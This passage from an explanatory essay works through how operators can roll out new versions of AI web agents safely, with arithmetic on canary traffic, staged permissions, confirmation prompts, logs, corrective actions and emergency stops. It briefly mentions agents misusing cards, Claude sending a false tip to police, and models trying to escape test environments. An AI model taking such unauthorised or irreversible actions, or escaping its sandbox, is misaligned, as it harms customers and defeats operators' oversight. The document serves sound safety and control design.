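The models date from 2025 and the bookings were benchmark tasks, so the finding is a poor guide to how often current agents misuse cards. The researchers also checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not harmful actions that the search missed. The problem with the scores doesn't depend on any of this, as an invented comparison of two kettle agents shows:

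| Result of 1,000 runs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Returned the kettle | 800 | 800 |
| Stopped and told the customer | 190 | 180 |
| Returned something else | 10 | 20 |

The new version does harm in an extra 1% of runs, but a canary rule based on success would not detect this because both versions succeed 80% of the time.

### How much harm a canary can do

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 runs a day and the new version receives 5% of them. The extra harm by the time the operator withdraws it is

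runs per day × canary share × extra harm rate × days until withdrawal

The fault causes 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 extra harmful actions a day. The total is 15 if the operator takes three days to detect the fault and roll back, and 300 if the operator takes sixty days, which is somewhat less time than Anthropic needed to find the false tip.

| Canary share | Withdrawn after 3 days | Withdrawn after 60 days |
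|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 60 |
| 5% | 15 | 300 |
| 100% | 300 | 6,000 |

Traffic share and detection delay matter equally, because halving either one halves the harm. A 5% canary that runs for sixty days does as much harm as a full release that lasts three. But few operators would keep a canary at 5% for that long. If this one passed its tests after ten days and then received all the traffic, the harm by day sixty would equal that of a full release lasting 50.5 days (10 × 0.05 + 50 × 1).

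A smaller canary doesn't always reduce the total number of harmful actions, because it can also slow detection. Suppose the operator needs 1,500 canary runs to detect a fault that causes one harmful action per 100 runs. That takes three days at 5% of traffic and fifteen days at 1%, but 15 harmful actions occur in both cases.

When people review a random sample of runs, the canary's share of traffic also has no effect on how many harmful actions the agent takes, on average, before they see one. If they review 2% of runs and recognise every harmful action they see, the first one they find will be, on average, the fiftieth the agent has taken. If they review 20%, it will be the fifth. A smaller share only means that it takes longer to reach that number. A small share does reduce harm when the length of the delay doesn't depend on the number of runs, for example when the operator is waiting for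 refunds to arrive or for an engineer to come back on Monday.

### Releasing actions by reversibility

The operator can also limit what the new version may do, starting with actions that are harmless or easy to reverse:

| Stage | What the new kettle agent may do | What the stage leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Read | find the order and name the item it would return | everything after that |
| Prepare | fill in the return form without submitting it | the submission and the shop's response |
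| Act with approval | submit the form once the customer agrees | its behaviour when nobody checks |
| Act alone | submit returns that the customer can still cancel | actions that nobody can reverse |

The agent's choice of the toaster would show up at the reading stage, before it could harm anyone. But releasing in stages is slower and makes the agent less useful. If each stage lasts a week, the release takes a month, and for the first two weeks the old version or the customer has to finish every return.

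Software should enforce these limits, because an instruction leaves the model to interpret them. In Philadelphia, Claude had to judge whether a false tip counted as "destructive". The software could block all POST requests, which browsers usually use to submit forms, but many sites also use them for logins and searches, so the agent might not be able to find the order at all. A list of permitted forms for each shop is more precise, but somebody has to maintain it, and the agent can't complete tasks at shops that aren't on it.

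### Asking for confirmation

The new version can ask the customer before taking an action that is hard to reverse. This makes the agent slower, since a return requested at night may have to wait until the customer wakes up. Asking may not prevent much harm either. If customers rejected only 13.6% of wrong returns, the rate at which Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands, the five extra harmful actions a day would fall to about 4.3.

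Asking customers to confirm actions also affects the comparison between versions. If only the canary asks, it will look safer than it will be once the operator removes the confirmation step. Both versions should therefore ask during the test, and the operator should count each request that a customer rightly rejects as a mistake by the agent. These rejections show how often the agent would have done harm if it had not asked.

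### Records and compensating actions

To remedy the harm done by a withdrawn version, the operator has to know whom it affected. For every action that changes something on a website, the log should record the agent's version, the customer, the time, what the agent sent, and the site's reply, including any order or return number. Anthropic could tell the police about a tip from July because it still had the logs. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days and discovers a fault on day 60 could identify only about 150 of the 300 people affected. Keeping logs longer means storing more personal data, and taking a screenshot before and after each action makes runs slightly slower.

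A compensating action counteracts an earlier one without erasing it, as when the operator cancels a return, sends a correction or buys a replacement. It is best to prepare these actions before the release, because the time allowed can be short. If a shop lets customers cancel a return within 24 hours and the operator needs three days to notice the fault, the operator can still cancel only the last 5 of the 15 wrong returns. For the other 10, the operator may have to pay for postage or a replacement.

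A person or a tested script can make the corrections, but the withdrawn version shouldn't. Either should first check each order's current state, because some customers will have fixed the problem themselves and a second correction could undo theirs. Preparing and testing a correction for every type of action at every shop takes a lot of engineering time. An operator could restrict the agent to actions that have a tested correction, but customers would then have to do the rest of their tasks themselves.

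### A separate stop for severe events

Some errors are so serious that a single one is reason to stop, such as paying a stranger, deleting an account or sending false information to the police. The operator shouldn't wait for a statistical test, because a canary release of ordinary size is too small to show that such errors are rare enough.

The stop has to work faster than a normal rollback and cover runs already in progress, so it belongs in the software that carries out the agent's clicks. Anthropic built a similar system for its hacking tests after the break-ins. When a classifier detects that a model is trying to escape the test environment or has unexpectedly gained internet access, the system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A version for web agents would have to recognise harmful purchases and forms, which may be harder to distinguish from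 the agent's ordinary work.

Checking each risky action adds a short delay, but false alarms will probably cause more disruption. If the detector wrongly flags one run in 10,000, it will halt a canary with 500 runs a day about once every twenty days. After promotion to all traffic, it would halt the whole service about once a day. The operator can reduce the disruption by blocking only purchases, messages, submissions and deletions while someone investigates, so that customers can still ask the agent where their orders are.
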